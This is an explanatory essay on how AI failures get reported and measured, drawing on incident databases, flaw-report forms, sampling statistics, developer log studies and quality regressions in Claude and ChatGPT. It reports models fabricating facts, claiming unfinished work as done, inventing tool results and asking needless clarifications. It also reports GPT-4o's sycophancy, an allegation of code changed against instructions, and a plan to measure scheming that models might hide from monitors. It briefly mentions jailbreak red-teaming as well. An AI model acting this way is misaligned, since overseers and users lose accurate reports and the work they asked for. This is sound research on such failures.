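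Even a full trace might not show whether Claude intentionally sabotaged the code. Under Groenemeijer and colleagues' specification for the weather database, an event that is not clearly a tornado is recorded as a severe wind gust, with an optional note that a tornado is possible. Keeper's complaint could likewise be recorded as "code changed against instructions", with sabotage noted as a possibility. It could then reach QC1 before anyone knew why Claude made the edits. For QC2, an engineer would have to recreate the conditions and study the behaviour in detail.

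### How AI incident databases admit a report

The AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event even when they doubt that it qualifies. Its editors are more selective. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
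3. Did the system help to cause the event? The usual test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The fourth question excludes much of what users complain about. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", the database's category for hazards and concerns without a qualifying event. Degraded service doesn't count unless it had serious consequences. The three faults in Anthropic's products in the spring of 2026 would probably fail this test, even though Anthropic confirmed them. An incident count from this database therefore measures harmful events and can omit even well-documented failures.

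The guide also ranks sources. Public documents that directly establish the event, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, come first. Next are independent reports with clear sourcing, then specialised or local sources with facts unavailable elsewhere. First-hand social media posts come last, for use when they are the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate them. In practice, a user's screenshot carries much more weight if a journalist has already written about it.

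An event can enter the database without anyone having confirmed it. Atherton and McGregor describe the records as publicly documented allegations, not as rulings on whether those allegations are true. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for an unproven claim and state an admission or an official finding directly. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, the claim remains "alleged". Editors can also explain an uncertainty in a short note.

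Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 has many examples of this wording, including a "reported" deletion of local files by a command-line tool. Atherton also warns that cases linking chatbots to self-harm do not always establish causality. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and found that uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

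Careful wording helps someone reading a single record, but it is much less useful to a researcher with a thousand, because "reportedly" can describe both one person's post and a long newspaper investigation. The guide has no equivalent of QC0+ and QC1 to separate the two.

The OECD's monitor leaves the decision to language models. According to the OECD, the system examines about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. A small model, GPT-4o mini, removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly occur, or unrelated. The models also label each article about an event separately, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD's methodology page reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD does not independently verify the news.

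Taking the most common label can amount to counting one source many times. OECD's March 2026 entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* lists fifteen articles, all about the Observatory's original study. The system labelled fourteen of them as incidents and the other as a hazard, because it found no report of direct harm in that article. Since the articles share one source, the fourteen matching labels are hardly better evidence than one. The labels also record only what an article describes, and even a detailed description of harm can be wrong.

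The OECD is developing a process for open submissions and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These rulings and decisions would give some entries a much firmer basis than news coverage does.

### Structured flaw reports

Researchers who test models often report a flaw instead of a single failure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Other people can confirm a flaw by testing for it themselves, because it persists until someone fixes it, while a single failure may leave no trace.

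A report can be confirmed only if it contains enough detail. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, which variously covered the affected system, the harm, the supporting evidence and the steps needed to reproduce the problem. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, where the reporter was, since local laws differ, and how the reporter accessed the model. Claude, for example, is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box.

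Longer forms give developers more information but discourage people from finishing them. FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow. The form directs reports of child sexual abuse material to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal. It can also send one report to several developers and databases, which helps because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. The form's effect on the number or quality of reports is still unknown.

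An early public trial showed how much work it takes to judge such reports. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 flaw reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel that included the institute's staff assessed them. The panel asked whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. It did the easier checks first and sent most reports back at that stage.

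The panel most often rejected submissions because they showed one bad answer of a known type, with no sign that the problem was systematic. During the first day it introduced two prizes, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants soon found they could mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that conceal a harmful purpose to get past a model's safeguards. By the end of that day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The $50 prizes he won in between helped keep him going, and he learned to produce systematic evidence and left with $2,350.

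The software at the event recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show only the failures, as they easily could with screenshots. Four bad answers look much less alarming beside 196 good ones. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. McGregor and colleagues therefore recommend a reputation system like the one at Bugcrowd, which pays people to find security faults and can filter submissions by the sender's past success. Such a system is probably the closest equivalent in AI reporting to certifying storm spotters.

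### Reproducing a failure that happens only sometimes

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer may repeat a user's steps exactly and see nothing wrong. If a failure occurs with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
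|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

Ten attempts without a failure are good evidence against a failure that happens half the time, but almost no evidence against one that happens 2 percent of the time. At a million uses a day, a 2 percent failure rate still means 20,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the developer has recreated the right conditions, including the model version, its instructions and any files it was reading. If the failure depends on something the report omits, more attempts without that condition won't reproduce it.

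Because of this variation, anyone who requires a reported behaviour to be reproducible has to say how often it must recur. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of certain AI-specific risks. One category covers attacks in which planted text hijacks another user's AI agent, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high, since a vulnerability that works in only one scenario can still do substantial damage.

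The objection is right about harm, because an attacker can often try again. The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit checking, since a handful of attempts will usually reveal a behaviour that common. A fairer rule would require the numbers of both attempts and failures, and would accept a lower rate when the possible damage is severe. The number of attempts matters even with a 50 percent threshold, because a flaw with a true rate of 40 percent would appear in at least five of ten attempts about 37 percent of the time.

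### Legal duties to report

Some companies must report incidents whether or not a user complains. According to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require reports to the authorities only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. The AI Act's requirement applies to high-risk systems and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Such high thresholds would exclude most of what users report, very likely including Keeper's lost preferences.

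Mandatory reports could still be valuable for this position, because companies have records that users lack. But McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that companies have a strong reason not to write detailed accounts of how their products caused harm, because plaintiffs' lawyers could use them against the company. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being described as records of harm.

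McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, where reporting systems already exist and there is less political opposition. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incident types and seek to establish a path to federal reporting. McGregor believes the infrastructure to collect and share such data at scale does not yet exist.

### Delay, selection and the case for levels

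Confirming reports takes time, so the count depends partly on how many people are available to do it. If a team can confirm 50 reports a month, its count will stay near 50 whether users send 100 good reports or 1,000. The AI Incident Database logged 101 incident numbers in August to October 2025 and added 148 incidents in May to July 2026. More harm could explain the increase, but so could more press coverage or more hours of editing.

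The other main objection is that confirmed cases are an unrepresentative sample. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations. This fits with the Observatory's finding that the database had missed most of the incidents the Observatory recorded. Press attention also shifts. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's data into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of coverage. A theme's share can shrink because journalists have lost interest, even if the harm continues.

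Quality levels are a good answer to the complaint about delay. A database could publish a plausible report within days at QC0+, then raise it to QC1 if better evidence arrives. Someone looking for early warnings could read everything, while a statistician could use only reports rated QC1 or higher. Each record in the European database also has a revision number and the time of its last revision, so users can see whether an entry has changed since they last used it.

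The levels do less to correct for selection. A statistician limited to QC1 reports still sees only the failures that somebody had good evidence for, and some failures leave far more evidence than others. Silent changes to code, like the one Kozloski described, could be much more common than deleted databases and still produce fewer confirmed reports.

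## Third position: measure failures in the developer's own records

Even when no customer notices a silent change to code, the developer may have a record of that session and of all the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Supporters of a third position want developers to estimate failure rates from those records and to use user reports mainly as suggestions about where to look.

The main argument is that these records show the total number of conversations, which public reports don't. A random sample of conversations contains good and bad ones in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the overall failure rate, whether or not users report the failures.

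In the earlier example, reports doubled while the failure rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Random samples of 100,000 conversations from each month would contain about 500 failures and then about 400, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Samples of 10,000 would contain about 50 and then about 40, and chance could easily explain that difference.

### From a random sample to a rate

For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often conversations with Claude risk undermining a user's own judgement, which the researchers call "disempowerment potential". They looked for three forms of it: distorted beliefs about reality, moral judgements handed over to the AI, and important personal decisions handed over to the AI.

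1. **Define the failure.** Each form has four levels, from none to severe. Reality distortion is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
2. **Draw a random sample.** The researchers took 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.
3. **Screen out irrelevant conversations.** A small, cheap model discarded those with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. This left 110,233.
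4. **Classify the rest.** Claude Opus 4.5 assigned each conversation a level for each form, and for four related conditions such as emotional attachment to the AI.
5. **Check some by hand.** A person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time.
6. **Report the rate with its uncertainty.** Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

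For a rate *p* in a random sample of *n* conversations, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

That gives a range of about 0.072 to 0.080 percent. The range covers only random sampling error, and the error from the classifier's mistakes could be much larger. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the reported rate. A hand check of 50 conversations couldn't detect such a rare error.

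In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model also made the opposite mistake: it discarded 12 percent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Formulas can correct for both kinds of error, but they require good measurements of the error rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than "somewhere around one in a thousand."

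The measured rate is still useful for estimating scale. At 100 million conversations a day, it would mean about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

An overall rate also depends on what people use the model for. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one of the three forms, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the model stayed the same. A developer can see the mix of uses in its records and report a separate rate for each kind.

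### Failures that users like

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only for harms that users tended to regret, such as sending a message that Claude had written and then feeling it wasn't really theirs.

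A developer relying on these ratings might therefore learn about the regretted message but count the delusion as a success. This is strong evidence for the third position, because filtering and confirming reports don't help when the user is happy with the failure.

The same study shows how reporting bias can return. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to look for a trend in conversations that users had rated. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started giving ratings. To measure the trend better, a developer would have to take random samples regularly, before the records expire.

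### Clio and its successors

Developers can't have employees read millions of private conversations, so they use models to do most of the reading. Anthropic's system for this began as Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. A model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic. The system groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see the groups and their sizes without seeing the conversations.

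Clio has four privacy protections. The model must leave private details out of its notes on each conversation. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The model must also leave private details out of the group summaries, and a final check removes any summary that still contains them.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio placed 94 percent in the correct broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The researchers also audited the system using 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a large developer could easily afford.

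Grouping can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to define. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern not visible in any single conversation. But dropping small groups hides rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum and a sample of 100,000, a failure that occurs less than once in 2,000 conversations would usually form a group too small to appear. Classifying each conversation, as in the disempowerment study, avoids this problem, but somebody has to define the failure first.

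The protections also depend on models following instructions, so they have no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system based on differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's data can change the output. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights.

### Published figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious distress or dependence:

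| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

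These figures estimate how often ChatGPT could give a harmful reply to someone in distress, not how often it does, so they are closer to the denominator of a failure rate. OpenAI also says that unsatisfactory replies in these areas fell by 65 to 80 percent after an update, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. A 70 percent reduction could be a fall from 50 to 15 percent or from 1 to 0.3 percent, which would leave someone in a crisis with very different risks of an unsatisfactory reply.

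OpenAI's test results can't fill this gap. Its automated tests scored the updated model 91 percent compliant on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the company had chosen those conversations because they were difficult. OpenAI says error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use.

The company published no sample sizes or margins of error for its estimates of distress, though it warned that they could change materially as its methods improve. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Judging the replies is also difficult. Mental health clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

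OpenAI researchers later published much fuller figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. A grading model checked the final reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the rates of some of these kinds per 100,000 replies.

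| Failure | What the model does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 268 | 322 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates or invents the result of using a tool, such as a web search | 65 | 207 |
| Needless confirmation | Asks for unnecessary clarification instead of doing the task | 45 | 18 |
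| Unsafe help with self-harm | Gives unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide | 5 | 4 |

The samples contained about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Lying about tools more than tripled, while needless confirmation fell by more than half. Anyone who asked only whether ChatGPT had improved overall would have missed both changes. Complaints would also be a poor guide, because users notice an unnecessary question immediately but may never learn that ChatGPT invented a search result. The grader could also read the model's private reasoning, which users can't see.

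The apparent improvement on self-harm is much less certain. If the researchers used all 700,000 conversations, the GPT-5.4 figure is based on about 26 replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 5 per 100,000. Rates also varied from week to week, and for a typical kind of failure they varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Two weeks of data are therefore weaker evidence of a trend than the sample size suggests.

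### A base rate for scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that neither the Loss of Control Observatory's count nor laboratory experiments can establish how often models scheme. A developer could estimate this much more accurately by searching its own records.

The developer could begin with its employees' use of its models, which raises fewer privacy problems than customers' use. Researchers would search perhaps 10,000 sessions for cases in which the model acted covertly against the wishes of its developer or user, or reasoned about doing so. Open refusals wouldn't count. A word search might look for terms such as "sabotage" in the model's reasoning, and a cheap model could score each session for signs of scheming. People would read the highest-scoring sessions and use them to improve the search.

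The researchers could then run the improved search on about a million sessions, and later on customers' conversations through a tool like Clio. Someone with permission to see the records would check the most serious cases. Dividing the confirmed cases by all the sessions searched would give a minimum base rate, because the search would miss some cases. If scheming occurred once in 10,000 sessions, a million sessions would contain about 100 cases. If it occurred once in a million, the million sessions would probably contain one case or none, and the researchers could conclude only that scheming was very rare.

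OpenAI already has suitable data, since Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees in another part of their study. But they warn that detecting deception often depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intent. If a future model reasoned less legibly or learned to hide its intentions, the measured rate could fall while scheming became more common.

### What the records leave out

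A user report, such as Jake Kozloski's complaint about Keeper's code, could lead to a measurement. Anthropic could define the failure as a change to code that contradicts the customer's instructions, draw a random sample of coding sessions, and estimate how often it happens.

But published studies mostly leave out this kind of use. The original Clio study excluded business customers, including those who use Claude through its API, and customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain. The main ChatGPT figures exclude the equivalent business traffic, OpenAI's coding tool, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. OpenAI also analysed only users who let the company use their data. People who refuse may well discuss more sensitive matters, so the published rates could be too low for them.

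Failures are even harder to measure in models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no record of what happens. For these models, user reports may be the only evidence from actual use.

Even a complete record can lack the context needed to recognise a failure. If Keeper's engineers had agreed on a rule in a meeting and never told Claude, the session would look normal. The disempowerment study had the same problem because it examined each conversation separately. It found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of regretted actions in 0.018 percent. The researchers think these figures are probably minimums, since someone who follows bad advice and regrets it may never return to tell Claude.

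Random sampling also works poorly for very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Researchers can deliberately include more high-risk conversations and then adjust the rate to compensate, but they need to know which conversations are risky, and they could learn that from a single good user report.

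### Access for outsiders

The most serious objection is that developers would be measuring their own failures. They would choose which failures to study, how to define them and whether to publish the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers also face competitive pressure to keep usage data private, even when publishing it would serve the public.

Committing to a method in advance helps. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. To their credit, they reported the correction even though it made their forecasting method look worse. But nobody outside OpenAI could have checked either figure against the conversations.

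Anthropic tried a form of outside access in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights. The teams chose their own questions and could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse its models. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

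These terms are fairly strong, though the right to review accuracy could become contentious if a study found an embarrassing failure rate. None of the three teams set out to measure a failure rate. Stanford came closest by studying where collaboration with Claude breaks down, while Oxford studied users' feelings and METR studied productivity.

The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic, the tool gave them only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each. A badly worded question can produce misleading groups, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The teams practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't yet decided how far to expand it.

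Researchers can also use WildChat without a developer's cooperation. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of its conversations, had newer models rewrite the final reply, and graded the results. The estimated failure rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 when the researchers used recent private conversations. The method correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of failure 64 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. OpenAI suggests that such data may miss current failures because volunteers shared the conversations several years ago and people now use AI differently.

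An outsider could therefore use WildChat to question a developer's figure that was wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that was wrong by a factor of two. The same approach should work for downloadable models, although nobody could compare the estimates with a central record of their use.

A proper audit would need more access than either approach provides. The auditor would have to confirm that the sample was random and repeat the hand check on real conversations, with users' permission and under a confidentiality agreement. Reading a few hundred would be a much better check than reading the 50 that Sharma and colleagues used, especially if they included many that the classifier had marked as harmless.

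## Do users notice failures before the developer's tests do?

Developers test a model before and after release, mostly with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with scored answers. User reports would be of little use as a warning if evaluations usually caught failures first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of cases in which users complained while the company's own test results looked fine.

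### Claude in August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for an upcoming feature. Some users complained early that month that Claude had got worse, but the company couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Two more faults followed within three weeks, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

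| Fault | Models affected | What users could see | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, with no sign of the reason | August 5 to September 4 |
| A bad server setting corrupted the output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes made the model miss its most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | A prompt that worked perfectly once and failed the next time | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) |

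On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests made through Google's cloud service were affected, so customers there could truthfully report that nothing was wrong.

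According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing broken and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly replaced it. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand and attributes the whole decline to the three bugs.

The evaluations missed all three. The misrouting was hard to catch because it affected so few answers. In a test of 1,000 questions, a 0.8 percent fault affects about eight. Even if Claude got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than one percentage point, and chance alone can move a score of around 80 percent by 2.5 points in either direction. Claude also tends to recover from isolated mistakes, which makes the fault even harder to detect. Users could notice it more easily because the routing was "sticky", meaning that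 once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. An unlucky user therefore had a whole bad session, whereas an evaluation would have spread the errors over unrelated questions.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A post on Reddit may therefore describe a conversation that the engineers can't open.

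Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. This is decent evidence that it helps to watch the trend in unconfirmed reports, provided someone compares it with a log of recent changes.

User reports also helped Anthropic see how far the faults had spread. Anthropic first saw the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. It withdrew the faulty code from Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that matched the same bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there as a precaution. In its public status log, Anthropic thanks users for "detailed community reports" that helped to isolate the faults.

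### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three changes behind the spring complaints about Claude Code got past the company's tests in different ways.

The tests did show that the lower reasoning setting of March 4 made the model slightly less intelligent and its replies much faster. Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Anthropic learned from user reports that it had misjudged what customers wanted, which it couldn't easily have learned from an evaluation.

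Tests missed the March 26 bug, which made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, few of which would have left a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the bug even harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

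The April 16 instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. The broader tests found this fault, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have run them so soon without users' complaints.

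Most users knew none of this. The table shows what four imaginary customers would have noticed on four dates.

| Customer | March 15 | April 1 | April 8 | April 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, never leaves a session idle | Shallower reasoning | Shallower reasoning | Normal | Worse code |
| Default settings, takes long breaks | Shallower reasoning | Shallower reasoning and forgetfulness | Forgetfulness | Worse code |
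| High reasoning chosen by hand, takes long breaks | Normal | Forgetfulness | Forgetfulness | Worse code |
| Calls the model directly, without Claude Code | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

All four could have reported accurately and still contradicted one another. Anyone who pooled their reports would have seen a vague, intermittent decline, and ordinary grumbling gives the same impression. Sorting the reports by product, setting and length of break would have separated the faults, but few complaints include these details.

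Specific examples avoid this problem, as an exchange on the technology forum Hacker News shows. Stella Laurenzo had published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the model's requests to read files, run programs and so on). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarises her finding that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, thanked her but pointed out that, because of a recent display change, Claude's reasoning was no longer saved in users' files, so an audit of those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

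A few hours later, a user supplied identifiers for five sessions, and bcherny reported in another post having read all five. Anthropic's records showed that every request had used the high reasoning setting, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had invented details, such as a version number, on turns where it had done no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic could look up these five sessions, and they narrowed the problem further than thousands of files on someone else's computer had.

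Users' reports didn't settle the cause, though. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model adjust how long it reasons, and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another kept getting bad answers. The postmortem later that month did not list adaptive thinking among its three causes.

It also leaves part of Laurenzo's audit unexplained. She found that reasoning depth was already down about 67 percent in late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny attributed this partly to adaptive thinking, which became the default on February 9, and the hidden reasoning may also account for some of it. InfoQ's view that the symptoms she reported "align closely" with the three causes is therefore fair for March and April but not for February.

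Outside measurements of the decline vary a lot in quality. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that a security company's chief executive said the company had measured a 47 percent drop in code quality. Anthropic's 3 percent covers only one of the three changes, so the two figures don't directly conflict, but the gap is very large. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which three Claude models introduced vulnerabilities in 50 to 52 percent of tasks. Differences that small between models are not evidence of a decline in the spring.

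### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI received conflicting user feedback on an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update over April 24 and 25. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how ChatGPT supplied slogans praising hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

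OpenAI's evaluations and A/B test had generally looked good before the release. An A/B test gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company calls this the wrong decision.

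User ratings may also have helped cause the problem. The update added a training signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. People like being agreed with, so they rate individual agreeable replies highly. Those who complained had noticed a pattern across many replies, or had seen what the model would say to someone in trouble. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude, so the problem isn't limited to one update.

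Expert testers had spotted something before the release, so users weren't the first to notice. But public use made the problem clear to OpenAI within days, by Sunday, April 27. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's sycophancy problem lasted about four days, while Claude's misrouting and the lower reasoning setting each lasted about a month. Failures seem to end sooner when one person can easily recognise them. OpenAI had given everyone the same change at once, and a single screenshot was enough to show it. The stray Thai and Chinese characters were also easy to recognise, and Anthropic dealt with them in eight days. The lower reasoning setting was harder to recognise because no single reply could show that Claude was reasoning a little less than it had in February.

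Users can miss even obvious failures in work they aren't watching. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who could correct a bad answer in conversation but found that errors in automated work went unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". As people leave more work to agents, they may lose some of their advantage over the developer's tests at noticing failures.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse in 2023?

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had declined. OpenAI denied making it worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions and seemed to prove the users right. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of its programs that ran unedited and passed a set of tests fell from 52 to 10 percent.

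These results are weaker than they look. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, points out that the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. The newsletter repeated the test with composites and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really checking. It also objected that the June model lost marks for adding text around its code. The revised paper's figures depend on whether the code works, but extra text can still make a correct program fail.

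The March model was right on about 70 percent of the 500 composites in Chen and colleagues' revised test, which hardly fits a model that always guesses "prime". The newsletter probably got a different result because it left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March model could apparently recognise easy composites and guessed at hard ones, so it had lost some ability by June, though much less than the headlines suggested.

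The June model did better on other tests. Scores rose from 1 to 38 percent on questions that require several facts, and rose slightly on visual puzzles. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say whether such a model is getting better or worse in general.

The newsletter distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behaviour, which developers adjust much more often. A user whose carefully worded prompt stops working has a real problem, even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. Users might also think an unchanged model has got worse because they notice more of its limits the longer they use it. Each explanation could easily have been true of some users in 2023, but nobody has measured how many.

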